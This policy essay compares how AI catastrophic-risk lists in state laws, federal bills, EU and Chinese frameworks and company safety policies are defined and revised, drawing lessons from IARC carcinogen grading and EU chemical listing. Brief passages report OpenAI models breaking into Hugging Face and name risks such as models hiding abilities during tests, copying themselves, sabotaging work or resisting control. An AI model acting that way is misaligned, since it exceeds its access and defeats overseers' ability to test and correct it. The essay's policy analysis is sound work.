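New York and Illinois have adopted California's definition of "catastrophic risk". New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 people. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose definition Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to the other two. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois gives large providers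 another year to publish their frameworks.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, like the California and Illinois laws, clarifies that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage towards the $1 billion threshold. Otherwise, an AI failure that hurt nobody could have met the threshold by causing share prices to fall.

California's law requires an annual review, but the review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has duties under the law. It must consider international standards, comments from companies and academics, and whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it. The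 department could presumably mention a missing risk if it noticed one, but it has no duty to look for one, and it can only make recommendations to the legislature.

Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must also publish an annual summary of the "critical safety incidents" that providers report. These summaries could in principle show legislators that the list is out of date, but the law recognises only four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures somebody. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Under the statute's wording, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. Because catastrophes are rare, a reporting system that misses most near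 misses is a poor source of evidence about them.

New York's review is broader. From January 2028, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services must produce an annual report that includes any recommended changes to the law, which could include changes to the risk definition. The office can also write rules to implement the law and consider new reporting requirements, but the statute does not expressly allow it to change the definition itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the state's emergency management agency to produce a similar report from 2029, in consultation with the attorney general.

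The first official review that must cover California's list of risks is due more than two years after the state adopted the wording, and any change will still need a vote. This protects the list from sudden swings in attention, but it also makes the list very slow to change in response to evidence, even though models improve month by month.

### The federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares three federal proposals from late 2026 that would give a regulator a much larger role. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would set up evaluations of advanced models and could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's definition would remain in force.

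The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the version introduced in July as part of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft of the broader framework differs from the state laws by leaving "single incident" out of its definition of catastrophic risk and by counting some events as critical safety incidents even if nobody has been harmed.

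Leaving out those two words could widen the list more than adding another named risk. A model that defrauded thousands of people over several months could meet the damage threshold even if no single theft was catastrophic. Counting harmless incidents would also give officials a reason to revisit the list before a disaster. If Congress passes a bill with this wording, federal law could require a provider to assess a risk that California does not recognise.

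Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a provider releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office published its outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues say the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make providers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

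A regulator that designs the tests and can block a release will decide much of the list in practice, whatever definition Congress writes. If it never tests for manipulation, manipulation will hardly affect whether a model gets approval. Officials could respond to a new hazard within weeks instead of waiting for a vote. They could also respond to a frightening headline just as fast, so the bills would need a rule about what evidence justifies a new test.

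### China's catalogue

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, is much broader than any of these lists. It sorts risks into those that come from the technology itself, those that arise when people apply it, and wider effects on society. It covers loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, but also biased training data, job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots.

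The document's length is reasonable because it serves a different purpose. It guides the people who write technical standards and informs companies about what could go wrong. An entry does not by itself create a duty to test every model, so a weakly supported one does little harm. The framework does include principles for grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. If a regulator copied the whole catalogue into a law like California's, providers would have to assess dozens of risks with no more specialists to do the work.

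### The companies' own lists

State laws leave providers to define the capability thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. This gives the providers' safety frameworks some legal weight. In New York, for instance, a large provider can face a civil penalty for violating its own framework.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has unusually explicit listing criteria. A capability becomes a "tracked category", which OpenAI must measure and protect against, if the risk of severe harm from it meets five tests:

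- It is plausible, meaning that somebody can describe how the capability would lead to the harm.
- It is measurable, so evaluations can follow the capability as it grows.
- It is severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It is net new, meaning that people could not cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools that existed before frontier models.
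- It is instantaneous or irremediable, so that by the time anybody notices the harm, it is too late to prevent or repair it.

OpenAI's severity threshold is far higher than California's. Its "net new" test serves the same purpose as California's exception for public information. The test also works better than the EU's requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models. OpenAI gives 2021 as an example of the baseline, so a danger does not drop off the list just because every company's model now poses it.

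Like the practical criteria in the second draft of the EU Code, the measurability test favours risks that are easy to assess. OpenAI partly deals with this by keeping a second list of "research categories", which could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. Examples include models that hide their abilities during tests or copy themselves to other computers. In April 2025, the three tracked categories were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, while nuclear and radiological risks were on the research list. A second list lets a company study a hazard without claiming that the evidence is already strong.

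OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, included persuasion as one of four categories. The April 2025 version dropped it, and OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Persuasion probably failed the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it. A single false message on the eve of an election might be an exception. Measurement cannot have been the main obstacle, since OpenAI had already published persuasion ratings for several models.

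Three months later, the final EU Code made harmful manipulation a specified risk. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added it to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which already covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and models that might resist human control. OpenAI reached a different decision from the EU and Google because it used different criteria. The research on persuasion can hardly have changed enough in five months to justify both OpenAI's removal and the other two commitments to assess it. OpenAI used a test that tends to exclude slow harms, while the EU and Google were willing to include a capability that could distort important decisions at scale. OpenAI signed the Code, so it must still assess manipulation for the EU even though its own framework no longer tracks it.

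Anthropic's list has been shorter. In 2025 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, and listed cyberattacks for further investigation. A rewritten version in February 2026 covered chemical and biological weapons, automated research in areas that could upset international security, and sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily. The sabotage category is narrower than "loss of control" but easier to test, because evaluators can check what access a model has and whether it could misuse that access unnoticed.

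### Which risks recur, and who copied whom

Biological and chemical weapons appear on all of these lists. Cyberattacks and some form of loss of control over a model appear on nearly all of them, although OpenAI and Anthropic divide loss of control into more specific capabilities. All three companies list automated AI research, which the EU treats as a contributor to loss of control and the American states do not name. The EU and Google DeepMind include manipulation, and China's catalogue covers AI's influence on what people believe, but OpenAI removed manipulation and the states never included it. Discrimination is not a compulsory entry on any list except China's very broad catalogue, which is not a law.

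This agreement is less impressive because the eight groups did not reach it independently. New York took its definition from California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as "modeled in significant part" on the other two. The three state laws therefore amount to one judgement about which risks matter.

Companies also influenced that judgement. California's legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", and New York's legislature repeated the finding almost word for word. Both laws require large providers to describe how they incorporate industry-consensus practices into their frameworks. The chairs of the EU's Code acknowledged that they had built on company frameworks too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus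 on regulating frontier models through published safety frameworks. That consensus is real, but it started with the companies' own frameworks.

It is harder to show that governments copied the individual risks. OpenAI's four categories of 2023 were cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy, which match the EU's four specified risks almost exactly. But governments had already named cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation and problems of control in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, a month before OpenAI published its framework. Officials, academics and company researchers had been discussing the same dangers for years, so a common source is at least as likely as direct copying. The lists may also have converged because these are among the worst risks. Either way, a regulator should not count each new list as further evidence for the entries it shares with older ones.

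### How each list changes

The lists differ more in how they are revised than in what they contain. Lists in state laws are the hardest for officials to change, while a company can rewrite its own list whenever it likes. California limits this somewhat by requiring large providers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that removed a category as important as persuasion would probably now have to explain the change publicly.

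| List | Who decides | Closed or open | Stated criteria | Revision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office and the experts it appoints | Four named risks and an open category | Characteristics of a systemic risk | Review expected after about two years |
| California SB 53 | Legislature | Closed | Harm thresholds and three pathways | Annual review omits the risk definition |
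| New York RAISE Act | Legislature | Closed | Same as California | Annual report from 2028 can recommend changes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature | Closed | Same as California | Annual report from 2029 can recommend changes |
| China's Framework 2.0 | National standards committee | Broad catalogue | Principles for grading risks, not for listing them | New version came after one year |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | Tracked categories and a research list | Five tests | Annual review under California law |
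| Google DeepMind | Company | Named capabilities, which it can add to | Potential for severe harm | Annual review under California law |
| Anthropic | Company | Named capabilities, which it can add to | Potential for catastrophic harm | Annual review under California law |

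## How do bodies that list cancer hazards weigh evidence?

OpenAI and Anthropic set a few hazards aside for further study, but none of the AI lists grades the strength of the evidence behind each entry. The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has graded the evidence on suspected causes of cancer since the 1970s. Health authorities began asking it for a list of human carcinogens soon after it opened. *Evolution of the IARC Monographs Preamble from early investigations and reviews* (Saracci and Schubauer-Berigan) describes how Lorenzo Tomatis, who ran IARC's chemical carcinogenesis unit, realised that the agency could not provide such a list without first gathering and judging all the evidence on each substance.

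The first volume of IARC's Monographs, published in 1972, covered 19 chemicals. It reported no evidence that lead salts caused cancer in humans, but did not explain how the experts had reached that conclusion. By the end of the decade, IARC had defined terms such as "sufficient evidence" and sorted agents into the numbered groups it still uses. An agent can be a chemical, a virus, a form of radiation or a job, such as painting. The group reflects how strong the evidence is that the agent can cause cancer at all, and IARC leaves the assessment of risk to others.

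### From nomination to evaluation

Anybody can nominate an agent for IARC to evaluate. In its July newsletter, IARC (2026) invited nominations from the public, scientists and health agencies, and asked them to submit one form per agent and declare their interests. About every five years, an advisory group of outside scientists reviews the nominations and recommends priorities. IARC (2019) sets out this procedure in its Preamble, the rulebook for its evaluations.

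The advisory group looks for evidence that people are exposed to an agent and for some evidence or suspicion that it causes cancer. IARC then picks agents from the group's list for each meeting, based on public health priorities and whether there are enough studies to review. It can also pick agents that aren't on the list if a new hazard emerges or an old classification urgently needs to be reviewed.

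IARC's director makes the final choice of which agents to review. IARC's *Update on the Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026), a draft that went to its governing council in May, would give WHO headquarters three weeks to comment on the proposed agents. WHO could ask IARC to withdraw an agent if WHO had recently assessed the risk, or was about to, and saw no value in a second review. The director could still go ahead with the review.

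A separate working group evaluates the agents chosen for each meeting, so the people who set the priorities don't decide the outcome. IARC looks for members who have published on the agent or on the relevant methods and who have no conflicts of interest. Before inviting anyone, it asks candidates to declare their investments, jobs, consulting, research funding, paid work as expert witnesses, and any public positions they have taken on the subject. About two months before the meeting, it publishes the participants' names with a summary of their interests, so that outsiders can point out anything missing. IARC also bars anyone from lobbying the members.

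An expert who has essential knowledge but also a conflict of interest can attend as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists can join the discussion and help write the section on exposure, but they may not draft anything about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. Observers with scientific credentials can also attend, and can speak when the chair allows it.

IARC's staff search the scientific literature and issue a public call for data. With few exceptions, the working group considers only studies that journals have published or accepted, because anyone can check them. Members often do research in the field themselves, so someone unconnected with a study must write or review its summary, and someone unconnected with it must lead the discussion.

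IARC's working group meets for about eight days. Subgroups on exposure, human studies, animal studies and mechanisms revise their drafts, which stay private, and the last three each propose a rating for the strength of their evidence. The full group then reviews everything together, and the chair proposes an overall classification. IARC aims for consensus, meaning broad agreement but not necessarily unanimity, so the chair polls members only if agreement isn't apparent. If substantial differences remain, the published volume may describe the competing interpretations and how much support each had.

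IARC's most recent evaluation, of cannabis smoking, illustrates the timetable. IARC's *Preliminary List of Agents* (2025) announced the topic on 20 October 2025. Experts had until December to apply, and researchers could submit data until 10 October 2026. The working group met from 3 to 10 November. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Smoking weed is 'probably carcinogenic' to humans, WHO research agency says*, the verdict came out on 4 December and the full review is due in another 12 to 16 months. The Preamble's target is nine months. The verdict therefore came more than a year after the announcement, and the full review is due more than two years after it, not counting any earlier wait on the priority list.

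### Three streams of evidence

The first stream comes from studies of cancer in people. The evidence is "sufficient" if the studies show a link and the group can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. Confounding means that something else explains the link. For instance, many people who smoke cannabis also smoke tobacco. The evidence is "limited" if a causal explanation is credible but the group can't rule out the alternatives. It is "inadequate" if the studies are too poor or inconsistent to support a conclusion, or if there are none.

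The second stream of evidence is animal experiments. This evidence is usually considered sufficient if the agent increased malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. A single study can be enough if the results are unusually striking.

The third stream is mechanistic evidence, which concerns how an agent might cause cancer. IARC checks whether the agent has any of ten "key characteristics" that known carcinogens tend to share, such as damaging DNA, causing chronic inflammation or suppressing the immune system. IARC calls this evidence "strong" if several different kinds of experiment give consistent results. It gives the most weight to evidence from people exposed to the agent, less to evidence from human cells or tissues, and the least to evidence from other experimental systems.

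Mechanistic evidence can also group an agent with known carcinogens because they act in a similar way. It can instead weaken the case that an agent causes cancer in humans, by showing that whatever causes tumours in a laboratory animal does not happen in people.

The 2019 Preamble combines the streams as follows.

| Human evidence | Animal evidence | Mechanistic evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
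| Sufficient | Any | Any | Group 1, carcinogenic |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | Group 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or experimental systems, limited, or inadequate | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | Group 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong, from any of the three sources | Group 2A |
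| Limited or inadequate | Any | Strong, agent belongs to a class of known or probable carcinogens | Group 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in experimental systems only, limited, or inadequate | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong, from any of the three sources | Group 2B |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong, mechanism does not operate in humans | Group 2B |
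| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, mechanism does not operate in humans | Group 3, not classifiable |
| All other combinations | | | Group 3 |

The terms "probably" (Group 2A) and "possibly" (Group 2B) have no numerical meaning. Group 2A requires stronger evidence that an agent causes cancer than Group 2B does, regardless of how many cancers the agent causes. A working group can depart from the table in exceptional cases if it clearly explains why.

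For cannabis smoking, for example, the working group found limited evidence in humans, from studies linking it to testicular cancer. That rules out the top row, so cannabis smoking could reach Group 1 only through the second row, which requires sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence from exposed people. The group also found strong mechanistic evidence that cannabis smoke triggers biological changes associated with cancer. It classified cannabis smoking in Group 2A because limited human evidence and strong mechanistic evidence are enough for that group, however weak the animal evidence is. If the mechanistic evidence had been weaker, cannabis smoking would have been in Group 2A with sufficient animal evidence and in Group 2B without it.

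### When human data are thin

Until the early 1990s, an agent could enter Group 1 only if studies of people provided sufficient evidence that it caused cancer. That meant waiting until enough people had developed cancer for researchers to detect a pattern, which can take decades. Saracci and Schubauer-Berigan explain that in 1991 a working group allowed an exception for agents with sufficient animal evidence and strong evidence of a relevant mechanism in exposed people.

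IARC took this route in 2023 for PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings. Human studies provided only limited evidence that PFOA causes kidney and testicular cancer. The working group still put it in Group 1 because the animal evidence was sufficient and studies of exposed people showed that PFOA suppressed the immune system and altered how genes are switched on and off.

At first, working groups used mechanistic evidence mainly to adjust classifications they had already reached from human and animal studies. According to notes in a list from IARC (2019), other data helped to raise phenacetin, a painkiller, to Group 1 and to lower amitrole, a weedkiller, to Group 3. The 2019 Preamble made mechanistic evidence a full third stream, alongside human and animal studies. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) gives practical reasons for the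 change: laboratories were doing fewer conventional animal studies and more research on mechanisms, and newer agents might have no useful human studies.

In June 2026, mechanistic evidence changed the classification of one of three phthalates, chemicals that make plastics flexible. A working group found inadequate human evidence and strong mechanistic evidence for all three. Two also had sufficient animal evidence, which was enough on its own to put them in Group 2B. The third, dibutyl phthalate, had only limited animal evidence and was placed in Group 2B instead of Group 3 because of the mechanistic evidence.

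The drawback is that an agent can have some of the ten key characteristics of carcinogens without causing cancer. Vigorous exercise, for example, causes oxidative stress, which is one of them. IARC reduces the risk of false alarms by requiring consistent results from several kinds of experiment, and by capping most agents at Group 2B if they have only strong mechanistic evidence. An agent whose mechanism places it in a class with known or probable carcinogens can reach Group 2A. This seems a reasonable balance, because a working group can flag a danger before the cancers appear, and readers can see from the grade that nobody has yet shown that the agent causes cancer in people.

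### What the totals show

IARC's online database gave these totals in July 2026, before the cannabis decision:

| Classification | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 135 | 13% |
| Group 2A | 98 | 9% |
| Group 2B | 329 | 31% |
| Group 3 | 498 | 47% |
| Total | 1,060 | 100% |

IARC has classified more than half of the agents it has reviewed as at least possibly carcinogenic. These agents are more likely to cause cancer than chemicals picked at random, because IARC examines only agents that somebody already suspects. The totals therefore don't show how common carcinogens are among the many thousands of substances that IARC has never reviewed.

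Selection also affects how the totals change. An older IARC list, covering volumes 1 to 117 of the Monographs, has 998 agents, with 505 in Group 3. The total has since grown by 62, with the top three groups gaining 70 and Group 3 shrinking slightly. Advisory groups tend to pick agents with new evidence that they may cause cancer, including some that earlier working groups couldn't classify. Mechanistic evidence now has a larger role, which makes it easier for those agents to move into a higher group.

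IARC rarely concludes that an agent is unlikely to cause cancer. Its Group 4, for agents that are "probably not carcinogenic", had a single member, and IARC abolished the group in 2019. A working group can now add a sentence to a Group 3 entry saying that an agent is well studied and shows no evidence of carcinogenic activity, but Group 3 itself is not a finding of safety and often means that the research has large gaps. Ruling out a hazard is difficult partly because no study can exclude a very small effect. Still, putting well-tested agents in the same group as barely tested ones loses information that a reader would want.

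Group 1, the top category, has been stable. In 2008 and 2009, six working groups reviewed every agent in it and moved only one down, a type of human papillomavirus. The simpler explanation is that Group 1 has a demanding standard, and evidence that has already ruled out chance, bias and confounding should not often be overturned. Reviewers could also be reluctant to change an established classification.

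### Glyphosate and aspartame

In March 2015, IARC put glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, in Group 2A. The working group found limited evidence that it causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma (a cancer of the immune system) in people, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong evidence that it damages DNA and causes oxidative stress. Eight months later, the EU's food safety agency, EFSA, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. In 2016, an expert meeting on pesticide residues run jointly by WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization found that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to people through their diet.

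People often explain the conflict by saying that IARC assesses hazards and the other bodies assess risks. This explains why the joint meeting's conclusion differed from IARC's. The joint meeting considered the small amounts of glyphosate that people eat, whereas IARC also considered farm workers, who may handle much more, so the two conclusions are compatible.

The explanation doesn't work for EFSA, which was also judging whether glyphosate is a hazard. EFSA reached a different answer for several reasons:

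- It assessed pure glyphosate, because EU law requires regulators to approve the active ingredient separately. IARC also counted studies of the products that people spray, which contain other chemicals.
- It had access to unpublished studies that companies had submitted to regulators. IARC relied on publicly available evidence.
- The two bodies interpreted some of the same mouse experiments differently. IARC gave weight to tests for a rising trend in tumours as the dose increased. The EU assessment put more weight on whether each treated group differed from the untreated animals, and on how often such tumours appear in untreated mice generally.

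These are ordinary scientific disagreements, and calling them a confusion between hazard and risk makes them look easier to resolve than they are. Research since 2015 has not settled whether glyphosate causes cancer. A US study of about 54,000 people licensed to apply pesticides found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A 2019 analysis combined this study with earlier ones, focused on the most heavily exposed people, and estimated that their risk was about 41 percent higher. "Limited" still looks like a fair description of the evidence from studies of people.

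Aspartame, a sweetener common in diet drinks, fits the standard explanation better. In July 2023, IARC put it in Group 2B because of limited evidence that it causes liver cancer. On the same day, the joint WHO and Food and Agriculture Organization committee on food additives kept its acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. An adult weighing 70 kilograms would need to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet soda a day to exceed that, assuming 200 to 300 milligrams of aspartame per can. The committee also found the evidence of harm in people unconvincing, so it was somewhat more sceptical than IARC about the hazard itself. But both bodies thought the evidence was weak, and Group 2B is a category for weak evidence.

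WHO had coordinated the two announcements, and the draft procedure of 2026 would make this routine for agents in food. IARC would agree the timing with the secretariats of the food committees and, where appropriate, explain the context of the risk assessment in its announcements. Publishing the two results together takes little effort and should prevent much of the confusion that followed the glyphosate decision, although two panels could still interpret the same studies differently.

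### Is a hazard list misleading?

Alan Boobis, a British toxicologist, and several colleagues argued in 2016 that classifying agents by hazard alone is outdated, because it groups together substances of very different potency. Processed meat and mustard gas, for example, are both in Group 1, so a shopper can't tell from the classification how much eating bacon raises the risk of cancer.

IARC treats identifying a hazard as only the first step and says governments should do the rest. It lists hazards even where the risk appears low, because many people may be exposed at low levels, and in many populations nobody has measured the exposure. Risk also varies with the place and the job. A single worldwide risk rating for a solvent could not be accurate for both somebody who works with it all day and somebody who opens a tin once a year. A hazard classification applies to both, and each country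 can assess its own exposures.

A group of scientists defended IARC in *IARC Monographs*, a commentary published in 2015, a few weeks before the glyphosate decision. They examined earlier complaints that working groups had failed to recognize weak studies and let bias affect their results, and found the complaints "unconvincing". They argued that disagreement by individual scientists is not evidence that the process has failed. That point is fair, but many of the commentary's writers had served on IARC's working groups, so they were hardly neutral.

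The defenders are right about the method, but much of the public doesn't understand it, as the critics say. When IARC announced its cannabis classification, shares in four cannabis companies fell by between 1 and 7 percent, although IARC had not estimated how many smokers would get cancer. Investors may have been anticipating lawsuits or new rules, which would be rational. Either way, people treat a listing as news about danger, and IARC can't fully prevent that by explaining its terms. Publishing a rough indication of potency or exposure next to each classification, wherever the data exist, would help.

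### Conflicts of interest

The glyphosate decision also led to a bitter dispute about the experts' independence. Christopher Portier, a retired US government scientist, was working part-time with an environmental group, so he attended the 2015 meeting as an invited specialist and had no part in the evaluation. He had, however, chaired the advisory group that recommended glyphosate for review. Soon after the meeting, he became a paid consultant to law firms suing over glyphosate. Critics said this tainted the decision, but Portier denied that the money had influenced his views.

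Critics also pointed to Aaron Blair, an epidemiologist who chaired the working group. Blair testified in 2017 that he had known about unpublished data from the US study of pesticide users, which showed no link to lymphoma, and that the data would have weakened the evidence for a link. The group did not consider them because of IARC's rule on published research. That rule protects working groups from unfinished or selective results. It was not designed to favour one side, since it also kept out unpublished industry studies, but in this case it excluded some of the best evidence available. Considering the data might not have changed the outcome under the 2019 table. IARC can still place an agent with inadequate human evidence in Group 2A if there is sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence in human cells, and the working group believed it had both.

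IARC's defenders, in turn, complained about industry influence. Court cases forced Monsanto to release internal documents, which showed that the company had planned a campaign against IARC before the decision came out and that its employees had discussed ghostwriting scientific papers. In late 2025, a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, partly because of concerns that Monsanto employees had helped write it without being credited. Boobis, who chaired the joint meeting that cleared glyphosate in food, held an unpaid post at the International Life Sciences Institute, a research organisation that received money from Monsanto and other companies. WHO said it had found no conflict of interest. Campaigners raised similar objections in 2023 about members of the committee that reviewed aspartame.

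Portier's fees were large for an individual, but Monsanto had a product worth billions of dollars to protect and could pay for studies, reviews and publicity over many years. An expert panel has to guard against both kinds of conflict of interest, and a rule that covers only corporate money would leave out Portier's fees.

In 2019 IARC tightened its rules. Working group members should not take paid work related to the agent, including as expert witnesses, until IARC has published the full volume. As written, the rule covers only working group members, so it would not have applied to Portier. It also expires on publication, so an expert could vote for a classification in the hope of consulting fees two years later. The new Preamble also partly deals with unpublished data. For pesticides and medicines, regulators and companies can submit unpublished studies if they make enough information public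 for others to judge the quality of the work and whether the reporting was selective.

Strict rules on conflicts of interest can exclude the people who know most about a chemical, because they have often worked for the companies that make it. IARC lets such experts speak but keeps them out of the evaluation. This is probably the best feature of its system, since the group gets their information without giving them a say in the result. It depends on honest declarations, which is why publishing the names two months early matters so much.

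### How saccharin came off the list

Taking an agent off a list can be harder than putting it on. The US government's Report on Carcinogens, which the National Toxicology Program prepares, separates substances "known" to be human carcinogens from those "reasonably anticipated" to be. In 1981 the program put saccharin, an artificial sweetener, in the second group because rats that ate large amounts of it had developed bladder tumours.

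Researchers spent much of the next two decades working out why. At very high doses, sodium saccharin changes the composition of a rat's urine so that tiny solid particles form in it. The particles injure the lining of the bladder, the cells multiply to repair the damage, and over time this regrowth can lead to tumours. Human urine is different enough that this is unlikely to happen in people. Studies of saccharin users found no consistent increase in bladder cancer, although they couldn't exclude a small one in some groups, such as the heaviest users.

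This evidence could not count for much until 1996, when the National Toxicology Program revised its listing criteria so that reviewers could consider whether an agent's mechanism in animals applies to humans. The Calorie Control Council, a trade group for makers of low-calorie foods, asked the program to remove saccharin from its list. In 1997 a panel of outside advisers voted four to three against removal. Some members worried that the human studies had not ruled out a risk. IARC reviewed the same research in 1998 and lowered saccharin from Group 2B to Group 3. The program delisted saccharin in May 2000, 19 years after listing it.

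Tumours in rats had been enough to list saccharin. To remove it, scientists had to explain those tumours, show that the explanation did not apply to humans, and produce reassuring studies of people who had used the sweetener for years. Some asymmetry is sensible, because wrongly clearing a carcinogen can kill people, while wrongly listing a sweetener mostly costs its manufacturers money. But saccharin stayed on the list for 19 years, even though it had an industry willing to argue for its removal. A mistaken entry for a pollutant that nobody sells could easily last longer, because it would have no such industry behind it.

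## What happens when listing a hazard triggers legal duties?

Unlike IARC's classifications, AI risk lists create duties, so older lists with legal consequences are a closer comparison. The EU's list of chemicals of very high concern binds companies. The US list of select agents, which are dangerous pathogens and toxins, binds laboratories. The US also lists contaminants that might need a limit in drinking water, but that list binds only the regulator that writes it.

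| | EU Candidate List | US select agents | US Contaminant Candidate List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes an entry | A member state, or the chemicals agency at the Commission's request | Working groups of government experts | Agency staff, who also consider public nominations |
| Who decides | The chemicals agency if nobody comments, otherwise a committee of member states or the Commission | The health and agriculture departments | The Environmental Protection Agency |
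| Timetable | Usually two updates a year | Review every two years | New list every five years |
| Entries | 253 in February 2026 | A little over 60 | 81 on the 2022 list, 88 on the 2026 draft |
| First consequence of listing | Companies must pass on information | Laboratories must register and accept security checks | The agency must decide whether to regulate at least five entries |

### The EU's substances of very high concern

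Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) first puts a hazardous chemical on the Candidate List, and the Commission may later add it to the Authorisation List.

The duties at the first stage, the Candidate List, are fairly light. According to Bureau Veritas' *Three new SVHC under REACH*, a notice from a product-testing company, anyone who supplies an article containing more than 0.1 percent of a listed chemical must pass on information about it. They must also notify ECHA if the total exceeds one tonne a year. The Authorisation List is much stricter, because companies can't use a chemical on it without the Commission's permission, as SpecialChem's *ECHA adds three hazardous chemicals to Candidate List* (2025) explains. If a chemical is put on the Candidate List by mistake, companies have to do some paperwork and perhaps lose some customers, but they can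 go on using the chemical. Officials can therefore reasonably list a chemical before anyone has worked out how large the risk is.

Article 57 of REACH gives six grounds for listing a chemical:

- It causes cancer, or experts presume that it does.
- It causes mutations that people can pass on to their children.
- It harms fertility or unborn children.
- It is persistent (slow to break down), bioaccumulative (builds up in living things) and toxic.
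- It is very persistent and very bioaccumulative.
- Scientific evidence shows that it probably has serious effects, which give rise to an "equivalent level of concern" to the other grounds.

A very persistent and very bioaccumulative chemical qualifies for listing under REACH even if nobody has shown that it is toxic, because nobody could remove it from the environment if it later turned out to be harmful. Two of the three chemicals that ECHA added in June 2025 met this test. Numerical thresholds, such as a half-life of more than 60 days in water, make the test workable. REACH thus treats irreversibility as close to sufficient for listing, whereas the second draft of the EU's AI Code treated it as one of ten considerations. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably the public release of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), since nobody can recall the copies.

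To list a chemical, a member state or ECHA prepares a dossier of evidence that the chemical meets one of the grounds. ECHA publishes the proposal for comment, and national authorities have 60 days to respond. If nobody comments, ECHA adds the chemical. Otherwise the dossier goes to the Member State Committee, to which each EU government appoints a member. The committee has 30 days to agree unanimously. If it can't, the Commission drafts a decision and the member states vote on it.

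Most proposals get through in about half a year, but the unanimity rule can cause long delays. In 2014 Denmark proposed recognising four phthalates as human hormone disruptors. The committee could not agree, and the Commission took until July 2017 to decide in Denmark's favour. The delay did limited damage only because all four were already listed for harming reproduction.

### The "equivalent level of concern" clause

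The last ground in Article 57 is an open category for hazards that don't fit the named classes. To judge whether a hazard is equivalent to those classes, ECHA looks at how severe and irreversible the harm is, how long it takes to appear, whether anyone can establish a safe level of exposure, and how much the harm affects people's lives. ECHA has used the clause for chemicals that disrupt hormones and for some that cause asthma. Manufacturers of two of the asthma-causing chemicals challenged the listings in court and lost.

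In December 2025 the Member State Committee used the clause for n-hexane, a solvent that damages nerves. The European Commission's *ECHA's Member State Committee December meeting highlights* describes this as the first case based on harm to the nervous system. ECHA added n-hexane in February 2026 together with bisphenol AF, whose listing nobody had disputed, bringing the list to 253 entries, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to list of substances* (2026). The Swedish Chemicals Agency keeps a database of substances that companies should phase out. Its *PRIO has been updated with information about new substances* (2026) explains that n-hexane meets none of the database's usual criteria and appears there only because ECHA listed it under this clause.

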